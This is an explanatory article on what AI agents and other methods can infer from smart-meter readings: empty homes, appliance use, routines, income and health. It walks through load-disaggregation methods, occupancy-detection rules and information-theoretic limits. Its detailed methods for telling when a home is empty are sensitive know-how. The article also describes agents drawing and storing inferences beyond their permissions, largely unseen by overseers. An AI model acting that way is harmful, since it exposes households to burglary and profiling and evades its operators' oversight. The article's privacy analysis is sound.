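# Limiting what AI agents may infer from the data they legitimately hold

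## What an agent can learn beyond the data it was given

An AI agent with permission to read a dataset can often infer facts that the data does not state and that nobody gave it permission to know. Smart electricity meters are the best-studied example. Suppliers collect the readings to bill a household, but anyone who holds them can also estimate when nobody is home.

Suppose an electricity supplier lets an AI agent read customers' half-hourly meter readings to check bills. One home normally uses a lot of electricity at breakfast and in the evening. Starting one Saturday in August, its readings stay low and nearly flat, at about what a refrigerator and a few devices on standby would draw. The agent now has good grounds to believe that the family is away, even though it has read only the data it was permitted to read.

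The data in this case is ordinary. ScottishPower, a British energy supplier, lets its customers choose half-hourly, daily or monthly readings for billing (*How does data sharing for customers with smart meters work?*). Across Great Britain, the default has moved towards more detailed readings. In 2018 a supplier needed a household's consent for anything more detailed than daily readings, according to *Smart Metering Implementation Programme* (2018), a review by BEIS, the government department then responsible for energy. Under *Decision to modify electricity supply licence condition 47* (2022), issued by the energy regulator Ofgem, households that get a smart meter or choose a new contract after the new rules took effect share half-hourly readings unless they opt out to daily ones. Ofgem wanted the data mainly for settlement, the process that works out how much electricity each supplier's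 customers used in each half hour. Large suppliers operated 39 million smart meters for electricity and gas in British homes at the end of June 2026, according to *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026).

### The meter and the agent

Power is the rate at which a home draws electricity, in watts or kilowatts. Energy is power added up over time, in kilowatt-hours. A smart meter records the energy the home used between one reading and the next. A half-hourly reading of 0.1 kilowatt-hours therefore means an average of 200 watts, but it doesn't show how power varied within the half hour. A two-kilowatt kettle running for three minutes adds as much to the reading as a 200-watt television left on throughout. Shorter intervals between readings preserve more of this detail.

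A home's load trace is the series of its meter readings over time. Half-hourly readings produce 48 numbers a day, or 17,520 a year, whereas monthly billing at a flat rate needs only twelve a year. BEIS notes that the meters can store at least thirteen months of half-hourly data. Many meters also record other quantities, such as voltage.

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a language model that can act by calling tools, which are outside programs such as a database or an email account. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, describe a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats until it has finished the task. The agent may also keep a memory that lasts from one session to the next. For example, the agent in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025)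 has a function that fetches readings from a home's smart meters, a tool that writes and runs Python code on data files, functions that switch devices, and others that create and change entries in its memory. Each of these has an innocent use, but together they could let the agent notice that the residents are away, record it and act on it.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (Martín-Abellán and Kröll, 2026) describes OpenMeter, a system in which three agents answer a utility employee's questions in plain English. One agent plans the work, another writes and runs the database query, and the last explains the result. Martín-Abellán and Kröll tested it on about 7.5 million rows from an industrial partner's meters, recorded every 10 or 15 minutes. They warn that such data can reveal occupancy, daily routines and appliance use, so they designed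 the system to run on the utility's own machines, or in the cloud only after the data is anonymized. Running it locally keeps the readings away from a cloud company, but the agents still read them and could infer whatever they imply about a household.

### Access and inference

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks to do. Access control is the mechanism that expresses and enforces that decision, for instance by attaching permissions to job roles.

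Suppose all of this works in the billing case. The agent proves its identity, its role covers meter data, and the database returns the rows. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, writes the underlying check as a function auth(s, r, t), which returns "allow" or "deny" for a subject s, a resource r and a time t. The family's absence is not a resource that an administrator can mark as restricted, because no row in the database holds it. The agent infers it from rows that it may read. A stricter check would not help, because the agent needs those rows to check the bill.

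Tallam considers an agent that applies some function f to resources d₁ to dⱼ, all of which it is authorized to access, and asks whether the result r is authorized for the person who requested it. Statisticians and intelligence agencies have long known versions of this question. Tallam argues that agents make it harder because f is a neural network whose behavior nobody has formally specified, the agent may choose its sources as it works, and the person who receives r may not know what went into it. The problem can arise without an attacker. Tallam has combinations of sources in mind, but in the meter case one load trace from one authorized file is enough to raise the question. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources and list limits on what an agent may combine among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

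If the permission check cannot limit what the agent infers, another control could intervene at one of four stages. The agent first *draws* the conclusion that the family is away. It may then *keep* it, for example as a line in its memory or a flag on the customer's account. It may *use* it, for example by delaying a phone call until someone is likely to answer, or by offering the household a holiday tariff that week. And it may *pass it on* to an employee, another agent or another company.

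An overseer can observe some of these stages more easily than others. Drawing a conclusion may be only a step in the model's computation that leaves no record outside it. Keeping a conclusion usually means writing it to a store, and passing it on means sending a message, so software can in principle inspect both. Using a conclusion is harder to detect than either of these, because an overseer might see that an agent delayed a phone call, but the delay could have had many reasons.

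Storing a conclusion can also change its meaning. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of users' reactions to what language models infer about them, treats an inference as a claim that the system has made from particular evidence. Many of the inferences that troubled its participants also misrepresented them or mistook a temporary circumstance for a lasting one. If an agent stores "away this week" as "often away", with no date, the record can mislead the supplier for years. A later section discusses which of these steps count as unauthorized, and by whose rules.

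### Who draws the conclusion

A burglar or hacker could learn that the house is empty by stealing the readings. The supplier, which holds the readings lawfully, could learn it by analyzing them for a purpose other than billing. The supplier's agent might also infer it in the course of its work, even if no one at the supplier wanted it to.

Encryption and passwords protect meter data from thieves, but not from the electricity supplier, which has the key. Researchers studying meter privacy recognized this early. *Smart Meter Privacy* (Rajagopalan, Sankar and colleagues, 2011) models privacy as a matter between a single household and its electricity provider. Computer security researchers usually call such a party "honest but curious", because it follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should. Lahjouji and Colaco assume this kind of data holder for most of the leaks they catalogue.

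An agent only loosely resembles a curious employee, who has to decide to look through customers' data and then spend an afternoon doing it. An agent asked to explain an unusually low bill will routinely consider whether the house is empty, since that is the most likely explanation, and it can do this for every customer. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that agents often hold broader permissions than any one task requires, and that people see less of an agent's data work as it becomes more autonomous. So the supplier may be answerable for a conclusion that none of its staff asked for or knows about.

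### From a reading to a probability

An agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate how sure to be of an inference. Suppose that before looking at the meter, the agent puts the probability that a certain home is empty in a given half hour at 0.4, and that low readings occur in 90% of empty half hours and 20% of occupied ones. Out of 1,000 half hours, the home is empty in 400, and 360 of those have low readings. It is occupied in the other 600, and 120 of those have low readings. The home is therefore empty in 360 of the 480 half hours with low readings, so one low reading raises the probability that it is empty from 0.4 to 0.75.

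Using odds makes it quicker to account for a second reading. The agent started at odds of 2 to 3 that the home was empty. A low reading is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely from an empty home as from an occupied one, so it multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 3 to 1. If a second low reading is independent of the first given whether the home is occupied, it multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, to 13.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93.

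Two readings are "independent given occupancy" if, once one knows whether anybody is home, the first does not help predict the second. Neighbouring readings are not independent in this sense. Rajagopalan and colleagues include the dependence in their model of the load: readings resemble each other over short spans because the same appliances are running, and over long spans because people have habits. A family asleep at one in the morning will most likely still be asleep at half past. Treating ten low readings in a row as independent would give odds of more than two million to one that the house was empty, even though the family was at home asleep.

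A careful agent would account for how likely the second low reading was given the first. If a low reading follows another low reading 95% of the time in an empty home and 70% of the time in an occupied one, the second reading multiplies the odds that the home is empty by only about 1.36. The probability then rises from 0.75 to 0.80 instead of 0.93. Several days of low readings are still strong evidence, because people who are at home eventually get up.

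Researchers score such guesses by precision, the share of "empty" guesses that are right, and recall, the share of truly empty periods that the method finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. In the example, an agent that answers "empty" at every low reading has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82. A middling F1 can mean little, since an agent that always answers "empty" without looking at the meter has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57.

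### What limits the inference, and what does not

Mutual information limits how much anyone can learn from the readings alone. Call the readings X and the sensitive attribute, here whether the home is empty, Y. Their mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In the example, the agent starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the home is empty (a fair coin toss has exactly one bit), and learning whether a reading is low or high removes about 0.38 bits on average. Rajagopalan and colleagues use the same quantity, averaged over a long series, to measure how much a meter leaks.

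The data-processing inequality says that no computation on the data alone can add information about the attribute. In symbols, for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

An agent can sort the readings, average them or feed them to a neural network, but the output will never carry more information about Y than the readings did. This is a theorem, and it holds however capable the agent is. If information is removed before the agent gets the readings, greater skill can't recover it from them, so removal is a more dependable safeguard than relying on the agent's lack of skill.

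The theorem has a condition, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, puts as "in the absence of additional information sources". A real holder always has some. Call this auxiliary information Z. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(X, Z; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(Z; Y | X),

where the last term is what Z adds for someone who already has the readings. That term is never negative, so auxiliary information can raise the ceiling and cannot lower it. Suppose the supplier's agent also handles customer email and has seen a message asking for no engineer visits in the second half of August. It might now start from a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.4, and a single low reading would take it to 0.98. Rajagopalan and colleagues mention a household's income as side information that could increase the leakage, and then leave the matter out of their model for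 simplicity.

Auxiliary information (Z) is hard to exclude when the agent is a language model, because much of it is general knowledge the model already has, such as school holidays, working hours and how much power refrigerators draw. Restricting access to files does not remove this knowledge. The agent can use it to correct mistakes as well as to strengthen suspicions. For example, if occupied homes give low readings 85% of the time at three in the morning, a low reading at that hour raises the probability that a home is empty only from 0.4 to 0.41. An agent that knows people sleep at that hour will therefore not report an empty home every night.

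The other way to recover more is to use a better method. This is consistent with the inequality because most methods recover much less than it allows. Sorting each reading into "low" or "high", as the example did, is itself a function t, and it discarded the reading's exact value and how the load varied over the day. An agent that uses the full load trace can recover more without creating any information.

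Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this exact by replacing the ideal observer with one limited to a particular family of prediction methods, and measuring how much X improves the best prediction that family allows. In Shannon's terms, for example, an encrypted message carries as much information about its subject as the plain text, given a known public key and unlimited computation. For a reader who cannot break the code, its usable information is about zero. Decrypting the message raises its usable information, even though decryption is only a computation on the data. They also prove that adding methods to the family never makes the best achievable prediction worse. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply the idea to what a learning system can learn from its data, and similarly conclude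 that the same object may look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power.

This means that a household's load trace can become less private even if no new readings are taken and access to it doesn't change. For example, a supplier that kept its 2022 readings can run a 2026 model over them, which may infer more than earlier models could.

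## How appliance use and occupancy are read from a smart meter

Load disaggregation, also called non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM), means working out which appliances ran in a home, and when, from the home's total electricity use. "Non-intrusive" means only that nobody has to enter the house to fit sensors. George Hart developed the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1980s, before smart meters, with funding from the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electric utilities. Utilities wanted to know how much electricity refrigerators and water heaters used in ordinary homes, and until then they had wired a separate sensor to each appliance.

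### Hart's method

Most appliances change a home's power draw by a characteristic amount when they switch on or off. Hart (1984), in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method*, called a recognizable feature of this kind an appliance's signature, and expected the appliances that draw the most power to be the easiest to identify. Hart, Kern and Schweppe, in *Non-intrusive appliance monitor apparatus*, a patent, set out a procedure with five steps:

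1. Measure the home's power about once a second and correct it for changes in voltage. A heater that draws 1,000 watts at 120 volts draws only 840 watts at 110 volts, so without the correction a change in the supply would look like an appliance switching.
2. Find the periods when power is steady, and record the difference between each steady level and the next. This skips the brief surge that a motor draws as it starts.
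3. Group together differences of about the same size. A size that recurs often probably belongs to one appliance. A rare one may be noise, or two appliances switching at once.
4. Pair each rise with a later fall of about the same size. The time between them is how long the appliance ran.
5. Compare each group with a table of known appliances. The patent's examples are refrigerators, at 100 to 500 watts, and electric water heaters, at about 4,000. The table can also hold typical running times and times of day.

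Hart's monitor also measured reactive power, which motors draw because their current lags behind the voltage. Hart's *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* gives the example of a refrigerator that draws 250 watts of ordinary power and 200 units of reactive power. A 250-watt incandescent lamp would draw almost no reactive power, so the monitor could tell the two apart.

Here is a short made-up trace of a kitchen in the morning, with one reading a minute.

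| Time | Reading (watts) | Change (watts) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 180 | | A lamp and devices on standby |
| 7:01 | 2,180 | +2,000 | Kettle switches on |
| 7:02 | 2,180 | 0 | |
| 7:03 | 2,300 | +120 | Refrigerator switches on |
| 7:04 | 300 | −2,000 | Kettle switches off |
| 7:05 | 300 | 0 | |

Hart's method pairs the rise at 7:01 with the fall at 7:04, even though the refrigerator started in between. An appliance drawing 2,000 watts therefore ran for three minutes and used 0.1 kilowatt-hours. A fan heater could draw the same power, but people seldom run one for only three minutes, so a kettle is the likelier match in the table of appliances. The 120-watt rise stays unpaired until the refrigerator's compressor stops.

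The method fails if the refrigerator starts at the moment the kettle stops. The trace then shows a single fall of 1,880 watts, which matches neither appliance, so the kettle appears to be still on. The method also fails if a 1,200-watt toaster and an 800-watt microwave start together, because their combined rise of 2,000 watts looks like a kettle starting.

*Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (Hart, 1989) reports a test of a prototype in three homes. The prototype identified appliances including refrigerators, a hair drier, a toaster oven and a water bed, and detected 75 to 90% of the times they switched on or off. Dishwashers and washing machines were harder to identify because they have several parts that switch separately. Light dimmers and variable-speed tools were harder still because their power changes gradually, leaving no step to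 detect.

### Hart's warning

The same 1989 article was mostly a warning about what Hart had built. In one of the test homes, he thought he could see from the plots that somebody regularly showered at noon, and the residents confirmed it. In another, he could tell when the residents made their bed, because it was a water bed whose heater ran for shorter periods when blankets covered it.

Hart feared that utilities would monitor a few houses for research, then more for billing, and eventually all of them, by which time surveillance would be routine. He imagined police checking alibis, burglars timing break-ins, and utilities selling lists of households that lacked a particular appliance. He also doubted that consent would be enough, because a typical customer would not understand how much the signal could reveal.

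Most of the engineers Hart talked to saw no danger, or suggested passwords and encryption, which do not restrain the utility itself. He instead proposed laws that would give electricity use the same privacy as a phone call, require written consent for load research, and ban monitoring for any other purpose, except perhaps under a search warrant.

He was writing about a special device that a utility would have to attach to each house. Smart meters now collect such readings routinely, though usually at intervals much longer than one second.

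### Why the total has no unique solution

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ask for Any Appliance*, write the meter's reading as a sum. In slightly simpler notation, for a home with n appliances,

x(t) = y₁(t) + y₂(t) + … + yₙ(t) + ε(t),

where x(t) is the whole home's power at time t, each y is the power of one appliance, and ε is measurement error. The holder of the data knows x and wants the y's. At each moment that is one equation with n unknowns, so many different answers fit it equally well. The reading of 2,300 watts at 7:03 could be a kettle, a refrigerator and a lamp, or it could be an oven and a television.

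A meter's total reading may not be enough to identify which appliances are on, even if every appliance's wattage is known. Twenty appliances that are each either on or off can be in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the total never exceeds 10,000 watts and the meter rounds to the nearest watt, there are only 10,001 possible readings, so each reading corresponds to more than a hundred combinations on average.

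The holder of the meter data usually doesn't know what appliances are in the home. Wang and colleagues used seven public datasets in which researchers had put separate meters, called submeters, on some of the appliances. Depending on the dataset, the submeters measured only 6 to 35% of the average home's power, and the rest came from unlabelled loads.

Disaggregation is possible because appliances behave in regular ways. A kettle has one power level, runs for a few minutes and then stops. Every method uses some knowledge of this kind, which is auxiliary information in the sense of the previous section, to pick the most plausible of the many combinations of appliance use that fit the meter readings.

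### Hidden Markov models

A factorial hidden Markov model gives each appliance a small set of states, such as "off" and "on", with a typical wattage for each state and a probability of moving from one state to another between readings. The states are hidden because the meter records only total power. "Factorial" means that each appliance has its own chain of states, independent of the others.

Let s₁ be the whole sequence of states that the first appliance passes through, s₂ the sequence for the second, and so on. The probability of a complete explanation of the trace x is

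P(s₁, …, sₙ, x) = P(s₁) × … × P(sₙ) × P(x | s₁, …, sₙ).

Each of the first n factors is high when its appliance behaves as usual. The last factor is high when the wattages add up to roughly what the meter recorded. The algorithm searches for the sequences that make the product largest.

Suppose the home has a kettle and a fan heater, each of 2,000 watts and equally likely to come on at 7:01. If a kettle that is on has a 1 in 3 chance of switching off in any minute, the probability that it runs for exactly three minutes is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.148. If the heater's chance of switching off is 1 in 50, the same calculation gives about 0.019. The kettle is almost eight times as likely to be the cause of a three-minute load. If the load had lasted forty minutes, the model would have given the heater a probability of nearly 1.

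Twenty on/off appliances have more than a million possible combinations of states at each reading, and an exact search has to consider transitions between them. This takes so much computation that practical versions of the search use approximations.

### Neural networks

A sequence-to-point network instead learns such regularities from examples. It takes a stretch of the home's total load and estimates the power that one particular appliance was drawing at the midpoint. Sliding the stretch along the trace one reading at a time produces an estimate for every moment. In the kettle example, a stretch centered on 7:02 includes the rise at 7:01 and the fall at 7:04, so the network can use readings from both before and after 7:02.

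Researchers train the network on homes with submeters, adjusting it until its output is close to what the submeter recorded. Nobody has to specify the kettle's wattage or running time. But a standard network of this type handles one appliance, so a holder must train ten networks to cover ten appliances. Because the networks work separately, their estimates may not add up to the home's total.

Wang and colleagues retrained several generations of methods on the same data and scored how well each detected running appliances. The factorial hidden Markov model had an F1 score of 0.35 and the sequence-to-point network 0.47. The best specialist model, a transformer called BERT4NILM, reached 0.57.

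Other tests report much higher figures, often because of how they are scored. A kettle that runs for ten minutes a day is off 99.3% of the time, so a program that always outputs "off" is 99.3% accurate but never detects the kettle. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy for this reason. Scores also depend on the test signal. *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (2026) tests networks under the demanding condition that the houses were absent from their training, but it creates each "whole-home" signal by adding up the submeters of only the four or five appliances the networks are meant to detect. A real meter also records everything else in the house, so these scores are probably higher than a supplier would get.

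### Detecting whether anyone is home

An observer can tell whether a home is occupied without identifying any appliance. People who are at home switch things on and off, which makes the load higher and more variable.

Chen, Barker and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Intrusive Occupancy Monitoring using Smart Meters*, used a simple rule to detect when a home was occupied. They took the home's average power for each minute and calculated the mean, standard deviation (how much the readings vary around the mean) and range (the highest minus the lowest) of the last fifteen readings. The threshold for each was its highest value between 1 and 4 a.m. the previous night, when only automatic loads such as the refrigerator should be running. They marked the home as occupied whenever any of the three exceeded its threshold during the day, and also during gaps of up to an hour between such moments. For the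 night, they assumed that people who were home in the evening stayed.

They tested the rule in two homes. To find out when each home was really occupied, they collected the GPS position of the main residents' phones every 30 seconds and counted anyone within 500 meters as at home.

Both homes were occupied most of the time, so always guessing "occupied" gives high accuracy. The table compares the rule with that baseline. The last two columns, calculated from the error rates Chen and colleagues report, show how well the rule detected when nobody was home.

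| Home and week | Accuracy of always guessing "occupied" | Accuracy of the rule | Share of empty time found | Share of "empty" guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home B, summer | 74.6% | 90.6% | 97% | 74% |
| Home A, summer | 83.7% | 79.1% | 73% | 42% |
| Home A, spring | 75.3% | 73.3% | 86% | 48% |

In Home A the rule was less accurate than the baseline in both weeks, but the readings still revealed something about when the home was empty. The rule found most of the empty time, while the baseline, which always guesses "occupied", found none of it. In the spring week, Home A was empty about 25% of the time overall and 48% of the time when the rule marked it as empty. Slightly more than half of those guesses were therefore still wrong.

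Home A was difficult because its automatic loads, meaning those nobody was controlling by hand, varied a lot. It had several window air conditioners, which the residents often left on for their pets when they went out. On one day that Chen and colleagues examined closely, automatic loads used 56% of the electricity and ranged from about 40 watts to 1.4 kilowatts. Such loads can make an empty home look occupied, but most of the rule's errors came from marking the home as empty when people were in and using little electricity.

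Setting the threshold from the night's average values instead of the highest raised the accuracy for Home A's summer week from 79.1% to 90.4%. Chen and colleagues knew this was an improvement because they had the phone records. An observer with only the meter readings would not know which threshold suited which home.

A trained classifier is one way around this problem. It takes quantities such as the mean and range, together with a record of when people were home, and learns which combinations go with an empty house. Wilhelm Kleiminger and colleagues took this approach in 2013. Chen and colleagues thought it might do better than their thresholds, but pointed out that someone first has to collect the record of who was home. That is a real obstacle for a stranger, but less of one for a company that already has such records for some of its customers, for instance from thermostats with motion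 sensors, and can apply what it learns to the others.

Chen and colleagues also tried disaggregating first and then looking for appliances that people operate by hand. They ran a factorial hidden Markov model on a week of data from Home A, and even trained it on the same data. When they filled gaps of up to an hour, the model marked the home as occupied all week. With a 30-minute limit, its accuracy was 79.7%, barely above the 78.6% for always guessing "occupied". With a 15-minute limit, its accuracy fell to 74.2%.

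This is probably because the events that best reveal occupancy are the hardest to disaggregate. Over 71 days, the residents of Home A operated electrical devices 7,765 times, and 39% of those events were lights, which draw little power and follow no regular pattern. The model also filled the quiet periods with many false events. The simpler rule avoided the problem because it didn't depend on identifying what had switched on. A defense that only prevents an observer from recognizing appliances may therefore fail to hide occupancy.

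### Language models as disaggregators

With all of these methods, somebody has to build or train a tool for each kind of question. A general-purpose language model might make that unnecessary.

In *Prompting Large Language Models for Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary language models a home's readings as a list of numbers, one every six seconds, and asked which appliances were on at each moment. The models had no training in disaggregation. The prompt described each appliance's power range, usual running time and pattern of use, and included a worked example and the model's own answers for the end of the previous stretch of readings.

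On one day of data from REDD, a public dataset of American homes, DeepSeek-V3 achieved an F1 score of 0.59 with the full prompt. Removing the power ranges lowered the score to 0.30, so wattage was the most useful information in the prompt. Adding the time of each reading to the full prompt lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.48, even though people use appliances at characteristic times. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble handling so much information at once.

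They then ran larger tests on two houses. One was a REDD house whose data they had not used in the prompts or to train the specialist networks. The other was from UK-DALE, a British dataset, and for that test they trained the specialists on other data from the same house. These are the F1 scores, counting each six-second reading separately.

| Method | REDD, house 1 | UK-DALE, house 2 | Kettle only, UK-DALE |
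|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-point network | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The language models' main fault was reporting that appliances were running when they were off. DeepSeek-V3 detected 91% of the kettle's running time, but the kettle was off for about half the time the model marked it as on. The model did worst on appliances with complicated cycles, with an F1 of only 0.19 for the dishwasher in the REDD dataset. The models also sometimes returned a list of the wrong length, which the researchers had to trim or pad.

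Both models date from early 2025, and far stronger ones have come out since. The test also required them to read the numbers as text. An agent that can run code could instead program the threshold rule of Chen and colleagues in a few lines, or download a specialist network and run it on the readings. These scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent could infer from the same data.

A language model can also combine the result with other things it knows. Xue and colleagues suggest that a home agent could notice a washing machine running while its owner is away and flag it as a fault. An agent that did not know where the owner was could instead infer from the running machine that somebody was probably home.

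### A model that takes the appliance as a request

Wang and colleagues built FM4NILM specifically for electricity data. The user specifies an appliance by briefly describing in words how that type behaves, for example a microwave's short bursts of high power, and can add recordings of similar appliances from other homes. The same network handles every request without retraining.

During training, the network first learned to fill in missing pieces of 645,000 electricity recordings from the seven datasets, with readings between 1 and 60 seconds apart. It then learned to connect descriptions with appliances in homes that had submeters. A separate language model, which stays fixed, converts each description into numbers the network can use.

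For each moment, FM4NILM estimates the probability π that the appliance is on and the power it would draw if it were on. Multiplying them gives the expected power. If π is 0.9 and the power when on is 2,000 watts, the estimate is 1,800 watts. Wang and colleagues estimated the two separately because they transfer differently between homes. Kettles in different homes have a similar pattern of use, but one may draw 2,000 watts and another 3,000.

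FM4NILM's F1 score for detecting appliances was 0.556. BERT4NILM scored 0.571 but needed twelve separate networks to cover the same twelve combinations of appliance and dataset. FM4NILM estimated power more accurately, with an average error of 252 watts while an appliance was on, compared with 324 watts for BERT4NILM. To check that the network was using its input, Wang and colleagues measured average precision, which summarizes precision over all detection thresholds. It fell from 0.625 to 0.274 when they swapped in the description of an electrically similar appliance, and to 0.078 when they blanked out the meter readings.

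The overall F1 score overstates how well the model works in homes it wasn't trained on. The REDD and UK-DALE tests used later periods from houses that were also in the training data. REFIT, the third test dataset, was the only one whose test houses were left out of training, and the F1 score there was 0.32. When Wang and colleagues trained the model without any REFIT data, that score fell to 0.23.

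The researchers removed all microwaves from the model's training data, then tested whether it could identify one. It scored 0.31 from the description alone and 0.37 with ten recordings from other homes. For dishwashers, it scored about 0.12 regardless of how many recordings it was given. A microwave's burst lasts about a minute and fits inside one recording, but a dishwasher in REFIT typically runs for more than an hour, so each recording captured only part of its cycle.

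The model also did worse when the request was phrased casually, keeping 92% of its average precision for refrigerators but only 35 to 44% for microwaves, kettles and dishwashers. It overestimated total energy by a factor of about 2.5, partly because it assigned an average of 31.5 watts to appliances that were off. Over a day that adds up to 0.76 kilowatt-hours, more than twice what a 2,000-watt kettle uses in ten minutes.

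These failures matter less to someone who only wants to know whether an appliance ran than to someone who wants to bill for it. The model takes up only 15 megabytes and handles a request covering eight minutes of one-second readings in 5.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so searching a day of one home's data for one appliance takes about a second. When each appliance needed its own network, a supplier had to decide in advance what to detect, and the training left a trace of that decision. An agent with a model like FM4NILM could ask a new question about years of stored readings by writing a sentence.

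## From electricity use to habits, health and identity

A record that a microwave ran at 3 a.m. describes only the microwave. To infer something about a person, the data holder has to add an assumption, for instance that somebody in the house was awake and hungry. Methods for detecting appliances and occupancy do not cover this second step, which can go wrong even when the detection is perfect.

### Daily routines

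Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues (2010), in *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter*, recorded the total power of three homes every second for two months. Without a list of appliance signatures, they used an off-the-shelf clustering program to group similar stretches of the trace and give each group an arbitrary label. They noted how long each stretch lasted and how far the power jumped at its start. They then used times when the residents were away to identify and filter out appliances that run by themselves. For at least three days, the residents wrote down roughly when they used each light switch and appliance. The researchers used these journals to match labels to appliances such as the toaster and the stove.

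Molina-Markham and colleagues listed private questions that such a trace might answer. These are some of them.

| Question | Pattern that would suggest "yes" | Detail needed |
|---|---|---|
| Was the resident at home during sick leave? | Activity during the day | Hour or minute |
| Did the resident sleep well? | No activity for at least six hours overnight | Hour or minute |
| Did the resident leave late for work? | Last activity too late for the travel time on an online map | Minute |
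| Was a child home alone? | Activity typical of one person | Minute or second |
| Did the resident eat a hot breakfast? | A burst of microwave, toaster or coffee machine use | Second |

The last column gives the researchers' estimate of how detailed the readings must be. In their breakfast example, the stove, coffee maker and toaster could be told apart in one-second readings but not in 30-second readings of the same morning. The researchers reported no error rates for the answers, and three homes would have been too few to produce reliable ones.

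Most of these patterns have more than one explanation. Molina-Markham and colleagues suggest that activity every few hours throughout every night may mean that a newborn is being fed. But their data also included a dehumidifier that ran for two hours in every four, and an observer who hadn't filtered it out might have wrongly inferred that the home had a newborn. A quiet night is also weaker evidence of sleep than it seems, because someone lying awake in the dark leaves the same trace as someone asleep. And an observer can't tell from the meter alone whether a person left late for work, because that also takes auxiliary information about where the job is and when it starts.

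### Household size, employment and income

No single appliance reveals a household's income, so researchers look for statistical patterns in electricity use. Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues (2014), in *Revealing household characteristics from smart meter data*, used supervised machine learning to estimate traits such as socio-economic status. Like a trained occupancy classifier, such a program learns from households whose traits are already known, typically from a survey. A supplier could survey a few thousand customers and then guess the traits of millions.

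Reported accuracies for such classifiers range from about 70 to 90%, depending on the trait. As with occupancy, these figures mean little without a baseline. If 80% of the main earners in the sample have jobs, a classifier that predicts employment with 80% accuracy does no better than guessing "employed" every time. An accuracy of 70% for a trait that half the households have, however, shows that the readings carry information about it.

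### Which program is on television

Many televisions draw more power for a bright picture than for a dark one, so the sequence of scenes leaves a faint pattern in the home's electricity readings. An observer can record the pattern that the same broadcast produces on another television and search the home's readings for it. In an experiment with a calibrated, working smart meter that recorded every two seconds, Greveler, Justus and Löhr (2012) showed that this method can identify the program or video being played.

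In *On the Non-Intrusive Extraction of Residents’ Privacy and Security Sensitive Information*, Schirmer and Mporas tried to identify the video playing on a screen from a trace of electricity use. They tried several forms of elastic matching, which can stretch or shrink one pattern in time to fit another. They first subtracted the average level from each short segment of the trace, because a 2,000-watt heater would otherwise obscure a screen that draws 25 to 250 watts. Three of their four matching methods identified the right video more than 80% of the time.

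Tests of this kind make the task easier than it would be in most homes. *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* assumes about 20 possible channels, a single television showing live broadcasts, and no delay between the home and the reference recording. If a household streams films, the observer would need a reference recording for every film and would have to allow for any starting time. The method cannot work on half-hourly billing data, because each reading averages what would have been 900 two-second readings, which removes the changes from scene to scene.

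### Smoking, exercise and fruit

Schirmer and Mporas also tested how well a neural network could estimate residents' finances and health. They gave it a week of half-hourly readings at a time, taken from 700 London homes in 2013. The scores below are correlations between the network's estimates and the values in the dataset, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What the network estimated | Correlation |
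|---|---|
| Savings | 0.86 |
| Eating fruit at least three times a day | 0.82 |
| Regular exercise | 0.81 |
| Income | 0.79 |
| Smoking | 0.78 |
| Number of residents | 0.42 |
| Age of residents | 0.28 |
| Number of children | 0.19 |

The order is odd, because one would expect a meter to reveal more about how many people are using electricity than about how much fruit they eat.

The labels probably explain this. The dataset places homes in groups from Acorn, a classification that marketers use, and Schirmer and Mporas labeled each home with its group's averages. They used 50 homes from each of 14 groups, so the 700 homes had at most 14 different smoking values. A network that identified a home's group would score perfectly on smoking without any evidence of whether a particular resident smoked.

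Recognizing the group may not be hard either. The group with the highest average income used about 4,200 kilowatt-hours a year, and the two with the lowest used about 3,200 and 2,700. Across all 14 groups, the published averages for income and electricity use correlate at 0.74. The network may have learned little more than that richer households tend to use more electricity, since smoking and diet also vary with wealth. A supplier's guess at a household's marketing group is not evidence about anyone's health, though the household might well object to it.

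Their work on occupancy was also indirect. They predicted electricity use up to a day ahead, with errors below 2% when the network also had data from other households, and suggested that low predicted use would show when a home would be empty. In a separate test, they detected appliances, such as microwaves, that run only when somebody operates them. They did not compare either result with a record of when people were home.

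None of these studies examined patients. The question about sleep in *Private Memoirs* came from work on three homes and used a night with little electrical activity as a proxy for good sleep. The health scores came from many more homes but relied on less direct proxies.

### Why most positive findings can be wrong

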